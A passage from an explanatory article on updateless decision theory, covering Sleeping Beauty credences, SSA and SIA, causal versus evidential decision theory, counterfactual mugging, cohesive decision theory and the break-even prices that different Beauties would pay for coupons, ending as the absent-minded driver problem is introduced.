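# Updateless decision theory and betting without an anthropic credence

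## Why copies and memory loss unsettle the odds of a bet

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent acts on the rule that looked best before its latest observations, without first revising its beliefs in light of them. The theory has been applied to puzzles in which an agent may have exact copies, or may wake several times with no memory of having woken before. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty-five years about what such an agent should believe. Since people ordinarily bet on what they believe, this dispute also seems to leave the agent without a way to bet.

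### Credence and the price of a bet

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Decision theory combines credences with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

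Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and let *p* be the buyer's credence in heads. At a price of *x* dollars she gains 1 − *x* with probability *p* and loses *x* with probability 1 − *p*. Her expected gain is therefore *p*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *p*)*x*, which simplifies to *p* − *x*. Below a price of *p* she should buy, above it she should decline, and at exactly *p* she is indifferent. That is her break-even price, and for a fair coin it is 50 cents. (The calculation treats utility as proportional to money, which is harmless when the sums are small.)

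Philosophers also use the link in reverse, testing credences by the bets that go with them. A woman who would pay 60 cents for the heads ticket and 60 cents for the tails ticket has credences that add up to 1.2. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20 and pay back only $1 however the coin lands. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the buyer when offered but together guaranteed to lose money. Vulnerability to Dutch books is a standard reason for holding that credences must obey the laws of probability.

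This all assumes that there is one buyer and one ticket, whichever way the coin falls. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) defines a "Classical Observer" as someone who exists before an experiment starts and whose existence does not depend on the result. Nearly everyone who bets fits that description, so textbook writers have had little reason to mention it.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

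The best-known case that breaks the assumption comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Robert Stalnaker named the problem after seeing similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the version that most later writers use, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday knowing the whole plan. The researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. The problem is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads.

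Elga sets out two answers that come quickly to mind. One is that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2, as it was on Sunday, because she knew then that she would wake and so waking has taught her nothing. The other is that it should be 1/3 on any given waking, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow a toss of heads. Philosophers call people who accept the first answer halfers and people who accept the second thirders.

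*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) discusses a variant without a sleeper, called the incubator. If a coin lands heads, one person comes into existence, and if it lands tails, two identical people do, in separate and identical rooms. Each person knows the procedure and has to say how likely heads is. The structure matches Beauty's, with rooms in place of days. One difference is that nobody in the rooms existed before the coin toss, so nobody has an earlier credence to carry forward.

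Whether the two cases must have the same answer is disputed. An earlier version of Barlow's paper, *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (Barlow, 2024), adds an intermediate case in which distinct copies wake on successive days. It leaves the question open because the answer depends on what makes someone the same observer. That version also replaces the human sleeper with a computer program whose memory can be removed, so no forgetfulness drug is needed. With programs, it is certain that two observers with the same information will reach the same decision, whereas with people this is only plausible.

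### Two rules for the credence

Anthropic, or self-locating, credences are credences about who, where or when one is, or about the world given that one exists and observes what one does. Two rules for forming them dominate the literature, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named both.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a chosen group of observers in the actual world. For Beauty, Armstrong takes this group to be all the Beauties who wake during the experiment. The coin gives each world a probability of 1/2, which SSA then divides equally among the observers in that world. The one waking in the heads world therefore gets 1/2, and the two in the tails world get 1/4 each.

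Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from all *possible* observers in your situation. (Bostrom used the name for a supplement to SSA, but it now more commonly means the free-standing rule.) You therefore multiply each world's probability by the number of such observers it contains, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Heads has weight 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and tails has weight 1/2 × 2 = 1, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

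| Where Beauty might be | Credence under SSA | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The same figures hold for the incubator, with rooms 1 and 2 in place of the days. The gap between SSA and SIA grows with the number of people tails produces. If tails produced a million people instead of two, the probability of heads would still be 1/2 under SSA but about one in a million under SIA.

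Halfers argue, as already noted, that waking rules out nothing Beauty thought possible on Sunday. Elga argues for the thirder view without counting repeated trials. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday must be equally likely. Suppose the researchers postpone the toss until after the Monday waking, which changes nothing in what she goes through. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be waiting for the toss of a fair coin, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads-Monday and tails-Monday must then be equally likely too. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one, so her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

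Elga accepts the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and, on Monday, has not yet taken the drug. He explains the drop by saying that her place in time has become relevant to whether the coin lands heads. On waking, she gives Monday a credence of 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3. Heads has probability 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so her credence in heads is the weighted average, 1/3.

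The halfer position also has an odd consequence. In the SSA column of the table, Beauty's credence that it is Monday is 3/4, made up of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails. If she is told that it is Monday, she should therefore raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even if the researchers have not yet tossed the coin. Some halfers accept this. Others, called double halfers, insist that her credence stays at 1/2, but they have to change the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

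Barlow proves that three reasonable-sounding demands on Beauty's probabilities, together with a technical condition on events of probability zero, cannot all be met when the coin affects the number of wakings. First, if Beauty is told how the coin landed, she should think it equally likely that this is any one of the wakings that go with that result. Second, if she is told what day it is, she should agree about the coin with an outside observer who knows only that she is awake on that day. Third, if she is told nothing, she should give heads its objective chance. Thirders give up the third demand, and ordinary halfers give up the second. The thirders' method, with some plausible extensions, also leads to complete confidence that the universe is infinite, before any astronomical observation. Barlow cites a review whose author suspects that most philosophers are thirders, but a majority would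 not settle the question.

Long-run frequencies don't settle the question. If the researchers repeat the experiment every week, the coin will land heads in half of the weeks, and a third of the wakings will fall in those weeks. Nobody disputes either figure. Armstrong points out that being right "half the time" can mean half of the weeks or half of the wakings, and that the idea of a frequency doesn't determine which.

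### Causal and evidential decision theory

The same ambiguity affects bets. If the researchers offer Beauty a ticket at every waking and she accepts, she will buy one ticket if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The price she should pay therefore depends both on her credence and on whether she should take into account the purchase she makes, or made, on the other day. The two main theories of rational choice disagree on that point, and the standard example of their disagreement does not involve sleep.

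In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

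Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. The player's choice cannot change what is in the box. Let *q* be the player's credence that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a follower of CDT takes both.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed. Here the player works out how likely the million is *given* each choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box.

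Defenders of CDT and EDT have not persuaded each other. CDT's defenders argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both boxes. EDT's defenders point out that people who take one box mostly leave as millionaires. CDT's defenders reply that the predictor gave better options to people disposed to choose badly, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

The relation between Beauty's two wakings is somewhat like that between the player and the predictor. What she does on Monday has no effect on what she does on Tuesday, because the drug removes every trace of it. But she wakes on both days with the same information and the same habits of reasoning, so she will make the same decision each time. Decisions that match because the agents making them reason alike are called linked decisions. A follower of CDT ignores the link and weighs a single ticket,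 while a follower of EDT treats buying now as evidence that she buys twice if the coin landed tails.

Because of this, nobody can infer Beauty's credence from her bets alone. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA, because the first counts tails double in the stakes and the second counts it double in the probability. The same difficulty affects attempts to find the right credence by asking which believer does better. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) includes a proof that in additive problems, which include the usual Dutch book arguments, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected total payout, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes fails to. That favours thirders only if CDT is the right theory and additive problems are the right test. The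 paper also covers a more complicated game whose designer argues that, under either decision theory, the halfer chooses correctly and the thirder does not.

### Before the experiment and after waking

On Sunday evening, halfers and thirders both give heads a credence of 1/2. They also agree on everything else that could matter to a bet: how many times Beauty will wake on each result, what the researchers will offer her, and that she will answer the same way each time. They disagree only about what credence she should give heads when she wakes.

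People ordinarily change their probabilities when they learn something, and then use the new ones instead of the old. When Beauty wakes, it is unclear whether she has learned anything, and so whether she should still use her Sunday probability. Even a halfer, who keeps the same probability throughout, must decide on waking whether her choice counts for one ticket or two. On Sunday, she could have considered both days together and added up the tickets.

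The incubator case has no Sunday, but an outsider's view of it comes close to one. Armstrong uses "non-anthropic probabilities" for the chances of each world as judged by an outsider, someone who lives in none of those worlds and draws no conclusion from existing. For the incubator these are 1/2 and 1/2, because a coin toss decides between the worlds. Such probabilities, which hold before anyone takes the observation in question into account, make up the prior. The people in the rooms can work out the prior as well as any outsider can, although they were never outsiders themselves.

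Armstrong proposes to set aside the anthropic probabilities and look directly for the right decision, using only what halfers and thirders both accept. He acknowledges that this looks extraordinarily ambitious, since deciding how to bet usually requires a probability, and the probability is what the two sides cannot agree on.

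## Choosing a policy instead of updating

A rule of the kind Armstrong wanted already existed when he made this proposal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had published it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Dai had been using bets to test anthropic rules for some time. Two years earlier, *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007) had argued against a form of self-sampling with a story about a scientist who uploads someone's mind into a computer and keeps it prisoner there, with no hope of escape. The scientist will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner guesses correctly about the roll of a ten-sided die.

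### Dai's first version

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai has the reader imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, *S*, with access to its own source code. *S* receives an input *X*, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must output a decision, *Y*. Dai asks what follows if *S* returns *Y* on input *X* instead of some other output *Z*.

When *S* returns *Y* for input *X*, the most immediate consequence is that every program that runs *S* on *X* gets *Y*. A program that runs a different subroutine also gets *Y* if that subroutine is logically bound to give the same outputs as *S*. Dai calls these the logical consequences of the choice, and they don't require any causal connection. For example, two working calculators, one in London and one in Tokyo, both show 391 for 17 × 23, though neither affects the other. Dai's agent treats its decision like the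 answer to a calculation and counts what happens wherever the same calculation comes up, which is how the theory handles the linked decisions of copies.

Dai treats the physical universe as a program with *S* running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note of exact definitions, gives the value of answering *X* with *Y* as

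EU*ₓ*(*Y*) = Σ*ᴇ* *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible joint history of all the programs on the list, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that *E* happens if the algorithm outputs *Y* on input *X*. The agent returns the output with the highest value. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities *M*. He acknowledged that how an agent should assign probabilities to logical facts it hasn't worked out was an open problem.

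The agent never revises its probabilities in the light of *X* during this procedure, which is why LessWrong's members came to call the theory "updateless". Suppose that in one of the programs nobody ever gives *S* the input *X*. On seeing *X*, an ordinary Bayesian would set the probability of that program to zero and scale up the others. Dai's agent leaves the probabilities unchanged. When comparing outputs, it can ignore the program only if its output makes no difference there. Its output could make a difference if, for example, somebody in that program is working out what *S* would do with *X*.

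### The copies who must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai described a simple game that the first version of his theory loses. Omega, the forum's usual name for a powerful and honest being who predicts people very accurately, tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy picks option A or option B without talking to the other. If the picks differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise neither gets anything.

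On receiving input 1, the agent has to work out what its answer implies about the answer to input 2. Suppose it concludes that picking A means copy 2 picks A as well. Nothing distinguishes the two options, so the same must hold for B, and the copies match whatever the agent does and get nothing. Suppose it concludes instead that copy 2 will always pick the opposite option. A and B then both look to be worth $10, and the agent may as well take A. But the copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so again they get nothing. The game would be trivial for anyone who could plan for both copies beforehand.

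Dai's repair, UDT1.1, lets the agent make that plan. The agent sets its input aside, works out how well every complete mapping from inputs to outputs would do, and picks the best. It then gives the output which that mapping assigns to its input.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two of the mappings tie for best, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose the mapping in the third row, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B.

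Some readers replied that the first version can also win, given a suitable mathematical intuition. Copy 1 picks A if it assumes that copy 2 will pick B no matter what, and copy 2 picks B if it assumes that copy 1 will pick A no matter what. This is correct, but the agent's designer would have to solve the game first to know which assumptions to give each copy.

*UDT1.01* (2024), the first in a series of posts on making the theory computable, gives a more general diagnosis. It treats the agent in each situation it might face as a separate player, and all the players have the same utility function. Players who share a goal can still be stuck in a poor equilibrium, where no one can improve the outcome by changing only their own action. Suppose two copies in different rooms each get $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. A copy that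 expects the other to press button 1 does best by pressing button 1 too. An agent that chooses the whole mapping from situations to actions at once avoids this problem, because it compares $200 with $100 directly.

The repair covers agents with the same code and the same preferences. Dai left open how agents with different preferences should reach a good and fair joint outcome, and he suspected that no amount of reasoning about logical links would be enough.

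### The rule in its policy form

Dai's mappings are policies. Let π be a policy, π(*o*) the action it assigns to the observation *o*, *P*(*w*) the prior probability of world *w*, and *U*(*w*, π) the utility of what happens in *w* if the agent follows π throughout. An updateless agent finds the policy that maximizes

Σ*w* *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, π)

and, on observing *o*, does π(*o*). If there is an element of chance within a world, *U*(*w*, π) is an average over the ways things might go there.

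McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 is more general because it sums over joint histories of all the programs. According to Dai, the simpler sum is enough when what the agent wants to happen in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. The agent's preferences then reduce to a weight for each world and a utility function for what happens inside it.

The sum has one term for each world, however many places the agent might occupy within it. The incubator case has two terms, heads and tails, each with a weight of 1/2. The number of rooms affects the sum only through *U*(*w*, π), because a policy that two people follow has two sets of effects. Halfers and thirders can therefore agree on every number in the sum, provided they agree on what the people in the rooms care about.

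An updateless agent still uses what it observes, though the name may suggest otherwise. If its policy is to take an umbrella on a wet morning and sunglasses on a dry one, it has to look out of the window to know which to take. As *UDT1.01* puts it, "Observations are for locating yourself." The agent just doesn't go on to discard the worlds in which it would have seen something else.

The formula defines the best choice, but nobody could find it by searching every policy in any sizable problem. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, an agent might have to act at 1,023 points, counting the start. If it has two actions available at each point, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or roughly 10³⁰⁸.

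### When an updateless agent acts like a Bayesian

In everyday choices, an updateless agent does exactly what it would have done if it had updated. Take an observation *o*, and hold fixed what the policy prescribes for every other observation. Suppose that the action on *o*, call it *a*, makes a difference only in worlds where *o* occurs, and that *o* occurs exactly once in each of them. The part of the sum that depends on *a* is then

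Σ *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *a*), over the worlds where *o* occurs.

Let *P*(*o*) be the total prior probability of those worlds. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each is *P*(*w* | *o*) = *P*(*w*) / *P*(*o*), so the same sum equals

*P*(*o*) · Σ *P*(*w* | *o*) · *U*(*w*, *a*).

*P*(*o*) is positive and does not depend on *a*, so the action with the highest score under the prior also has the highest expected utility under the posterior.

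Dai illustrates the agreement with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if the ball is white, so a confident mistake scores very low. A Bayesian would state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start. Dai's agent instead looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score over all 10! orders in which the balls might be drawn.

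Consider the prediction *q* that it should make after drawing one red ball. In 2/9 of all the orders the first two balls are both red (5/10 × 4/9), and in 5/18 of them a red ball comes first and a white one second (5/10 × 5/9). The remaining half begin with a white ball, so *q* plays no part in them. The contribution of *q* to the average score is therefore

(2/9) · log₂ *q* + (5/18) · log₂(1 − *q*),

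which is greatest at *q* = (2/9) / (2/9 + 5/18) = 4/9. That is also the Bayesian's answer, since four of the nine balls left are red. The agent never had to set the probability of the orders that begin with white to zero.

### Linked choosers

The agreement can fail if *o* occurs more than once in the same world, because a single entry in the policy then determines several acts. Suppose Omega doesn't number the copies in Dai's game, so that both have the same observation. A policy of picking A earns nothing, and neither does picking B. But if the policy is for each copy to toss its own coin, their picks will differ half the time and each copy will earn $5 on average.

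An agent that treats the other copy's pick as a fixed but unknown fact sees no advantage in tossing the coin. If it thinks the other copy is more likely to pick A, it should pick B. If it thinks A and B are equally likely, tossing the coin is no better than picking either one. The agent sees a benefit in randomizing only when it considers what happens if both copies do it.

Beauty is in a similar position if the coin lands tails, since one entry in her policy settles what she does on both days. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the core of Dai's idea this way: until Beauty learns which day it is, she acts as if no fact settled whether it is Monday or Tuesday. *UDT1.01* gives the example of a person who is too tired to brush his teeth. He reflects that he will be in the same situation on many future evenings and will decide for the same reasons, so he is choosing for all of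 them, and he gets up and brushes.

### Counterfactual mugging

The other way the agreement can fail is if somebody predicts the agent's policy and acts on the prediction in a world where *o* never occurs. The standard example, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), is a few months older than Dai's theory. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game until now, so you had no chance to promise anything. Omega is honest and will never come back.

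| Policy when Omega asks for $100 | Tails | Heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Omega asks for money only if the coin lands tails, but what you would do when asked also determines what you get if it lands heads. A policy of paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 under the prior, so an updateless agent pays. An updating agent knows that the coin landed tails, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

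According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* page, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. The EDT follower's refusal is more informative, because that agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows how the coin landed, so paying can't be evidence of a better coin result or of a prize. Whether to update is therefore a separate question from whether to follow CDT or EDT.

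Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Dai, who models the game with the sides of the coin reversed, says only that paying must make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. If being a payer raises the probability of that prediction by *d*, then with Nesov's sums the policy of paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average and brings in 0.5 × $10,000 × *d* = $5,000*d*. It is worthwhile if *d* is more than 0.01, or one percentage point.

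Many people still find it absurd to pay, and Nesov admits that it seems so once the coin has landed, because nothing you do then can bring you the $10,000. He asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual world can count as winning. One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way and Omega came to apologize, saying you would have got $10,000 if it hadn't found that you would refuse to pay. You would certainly wish then that you were a person who pays. Before the toss, the two visits were equally likely. Another reader answered that they are no longer equally likely when you have to decide.

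A later variant from the forum removes the gamble. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the *other* side. Someone who pays on both sides is certain to end up $9,900 better off. Someone who cares only about the side that came up refuses either way and gets nothing. This result is awkward for refusers but doesn't refute them, because a person may consistently care only about what can still happen to her, and for her the payment is still a pure loss when she makes it.

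Another of Nesov's readers invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is above about 0.33. Whether to pay therefore depends on the prior, and on whether meeting Omega justifies using a prior that excludes No-mega.

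An earlier puzzle of the same kind, due to Korff, also came up in the same discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported on it in 2007. In the puzzle, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day and must decide how to treat the beggars.

An updateless agent doesn't pay everyone who makes accurate predictions. *UDT1.01* also describes a problem called XOR blackmail, in which there is a 1% chance that your house has termites, and the repairs would cost $10,000. You receive a letter from Omega saying that either you have termites or you will send Omega $100, but not both. An agent whose policy is to send the money gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time, so its expected loss is $99 in payments plus $100 in repairs, or $199. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there are termites,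 and its expected loss is $100, so the updateless agent refuses. A follower of EDT who has read the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites.

### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

Philosophers had arrived at related rules while studying agents who make a good plan and later have reason to abandon it. In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even when a fresh calculation would favour something else. Like Dai, McClennen judges a course of action as a whole and from the start.

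Updateless decision theory differs from proposals like McClennen's when the agent made no earlier plan. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) points out that such proposals require the agent to have actually committed herself to the plan at some earlier time. In Nesov's story, you learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you have no earlier resolution to keep. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it only needs to work out which policy *would have* looked best before the toss.

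Meacham's own proposal came out of a dispute with Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to foreseeable disaster. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Accepting one more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so at each offer she does better to accept. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

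Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's inability to bind herself in advance, not the theory she followed. Meacham objects that this only tells us that she would be fine in some other situation. It would be a good excuse if no rule could help an agent who can't bind herself, but one can. She can do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Meacham gives each comprehensive strategy *CS*, a function from decision problems to acts, the score

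CoEU(*CS*) = Σ*ᵢ* *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) · *iu*(*wᵢ*),

where *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences and *iu* for her initial utilities. She then performs the act that the best strategy picks out. A strategy of accepting the first hundred pieces of apple and no more scores almost 1, and Eve keeps her place.

This is very nearly the policy formula, and it appears in a draft dated May 2009, three months before Dai's post. Meacham called the theory "committal" in that draft, but philosophers now know it as cohesive decision theory. The most important difference is in the meaning of the colon between *wᵢ* and *CS*. Meacham leaves it open, so his theory has a causal version and an evidential one. Dai instead uses the logical consequences of an algorithm's output. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett develops a causal theory of policies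 with AI systems in mind, in which the agent also refuses to condition on certain observations.

Dai's algorithm takes a raw string of memories and sensory data as input, while Meacham's strategies take a decision problem, which includes the agent's current credences. A cohesive Beauty may therefore still need a credence on waking to identify which problem she faces, even though she evaluates her strategies by her initial credences alone.

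Meacham concedes that his rule also has odd results. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule tells her to go, even though she expects to drink. Any theory that scores a policy on the assumption that the agent will follow it to the end has the same problem. This includes Dai's theory, unless it considers only policies that the agent can carry out.

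## What Sleeping Beauty should pay, and which beliefs lead to the same price

Beauty has no trouble carrying out a simple policy about what to buy, so the drinker's problem does not affect her bets. Suppose that at every waking the researchers offer to sell her a coupon for *x* pounds. The coupon is worth £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. They settle all the purchases after the experiment, so she can't tell from her purse whether she has already bought one. She wants to end up with as much money as possible, and therefore adds up her gains and losses from all her wakings. (With other aims, she might pay a different price.)

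Her policy has a single entry for all her wakings. Suppose it is to buy. If the coin landed heads, she buys one worthless coupon and loses *x*. If it landed tails, she buys two coupons and gains 1 − *x* on each. Under the prior, the policy is worth

½ · 2(1 − *x*) − ½ · *x* = 1 − (3/2)*x*.

Always buying has an expected value of zero when *x* = 2/3, so an updateless Beauty buys at any price below about 67p and declines above it. The halves in the calculation are the fair coin's chances of heads and tails, so she never has to decide how likely tails is now that she is awake. She can't do better by randomizing, because buying with chance *c* at each waking is worth *c* times as much as always buying.

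### Four updating Beauties

A Beauty who updates needs a credence in tails, which is 1/2 if she is a halfer and 2/3 if she is a thirder. She also has to decide how many coupons her choice covers. If the coin landed tails, she counts one if she follows CDT and two if she follows EDT.

| Beauty | Expected gain from buying | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x* | 1/2 |
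| CDT thirder | ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = ⅔ − *x* | 2/3 |
| EDT halfer | ½ · 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − (3/2)*x* | 2/3 |
| EDT thirder | ⅔ · 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = 4/3 − (5/3)*x* | 4/5 |

The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both arrive at the policy price. The CDT halfer and the EDT thirder make mistakes that cost them money, judged by the expected values they would calculate on Sunday. At 60p, the CDT halfer declines, although a policy of buying gains 10p on average. At 75p, the EDT thirder buys and loses 12.5p on average.

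The EDT thirder pays up to 4/5 for the coupon, the same as a follower of CDT whose credence in heads is 1/5. Writers on anthropics call this behaviour "fifthing". The thirder's own credence in heads is still 1/3, but she counts the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and again in the number of coupons.

The double counting is easier to see if the researchers wake Beauty *n* times after tails. The policy formula multiplies the gain from a tails coupon by *n*, because she buys *n* of them. A CDT thirder gets this factor of *n* from her credence, and an EDT halfer gets it from the number of purchases she takes herself to be making. With ten tails wakings, the policy price is 10/11, or about 91p. A CDT halfer leaves the factor out and still pays no more than 50p, while an EDT thirder includes it twice and pays up to 100/101, or about 99p.

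Briggs turned this observation into a proof in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), showing that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are both immune to Dutch books in the original Sleeping Beauty problem and in variants of it. Briggs also constructed a Dutch book against EDT thirders. Conitzer points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking.

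### When only one purchase counts

Now suppose that the researchers still offer a coupon at every waking but honour only Monday's purchase. A policy of buying then commits Beauty to one coupon however the coin lands. The policy is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so the policy price falls to 1/2. The coin, the wakings and everything that halfers and thirders disagree about are unchanged.

The updating agents' prices fall too. A CDT thirder still gives tails a credence of 2/3, but half of that is for Tuesday, when her purchase makes no difference, so only the two Monday possibilities matter to her, each with a credence of 1/3. A CDT halfer, using SSA credences, gives 1/2 to heads-Monday and 1/4 to tails-Monday. An EDT follower thinks she also buys on the other day, but knows only one of the two purchases will count.

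| Beauty | Price if every purchase counts | Expected gain if only Monday's counts | Price if only Monday's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 2/3 | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 1/2 |
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | ¼(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 1/3 |
| CDT thirder | 2/3 | ⅓(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* | 1/2 |
| EDT halfer | 2/3 | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | 1/2 |
| EDT thirder | 4/5 | ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* | 2/3 |

Beauty's bets alone therefore do not reveal her credence. Someone who sees her pay up to 2/3 when every purchase counts can't tell whether she is a thirder who follows CDT, a halfer who follows EDT, or an updateless agent with no waking credence. These three will also agree on the price under other terms, so long as the gains from separate wakings add up and every waking feels the same. An observer could infer her credence from the price only by knowing in advance whether she follows CDT or EDT.

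Halfers can use this to defend their view. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) includes an argument that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty's problem. If that is right, a halfer can keep her credence of 1/2 and still pay 2/3 for the coupon. Thirders can't object that she bets badly, since she bets exactly as a CDT thirder would. They have to challenge her decision theory or find a case where her method fails.

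*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* proposes a way to make Beauty's bets match her credences again. Suppose the researchers pay Beauty in chocolate as soon as she chooses, and she cares only about the next few minutes. Her choices on other days then don't affect her reward, so she has only her credence about the present to go on. Conitzer, who wrote the paper, doubts that such a restricted case would teach us much more than asking for her credence directly.

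So far Beauty has been maximizing her expected money. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects this aim and gives her a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run. It is inspired by the Kelly rule, under which a gambler stakes the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest. Abramowitz finds that the best strategy is the same whether judged beforehand or on waking. With a strategy of this kind, a thirder is safe from Dutch books spread over time, but a halfer is not.

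A short calculation shows where the thirder's number comes from. Suppose that the researchers repeat the experiment every week and sell coupons at 50p, and that Beauty spends a fraction *f* of her current wealth on them at each waking. After tails, she multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* twice, and after heads she multiplies it by 1 − *f* once. The average weekly growth of the logarithm of her wealth is

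½ · 2 · log(1 + *f*) + ½ · log(1 − *f*),

which is greatest at *f* = 1/3. That is also what an ordinary gambler should stake on a single bet at even odds if the probability of winning is 2/3. At other prices the best *f* changes, but it is above zero only when the coupon costs less than 2/3. Concern for growth therefore makes Beauty more cautious about how much she buys without changing the price at which she starts buying.

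### The absent-minded driver

In the coupon game, nothing that Beauty does affects how often she will have to choose. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a harder problem in 1997, in a paper on decisions with imperfect recall, which means that the agent forgets something it knew or did earlier. (Barlow notes that another example in the same paper is essentially the Sleeping Beauty problem, three years before Elga's article.)

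A driver is going home on a motorway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second, which leads home, is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

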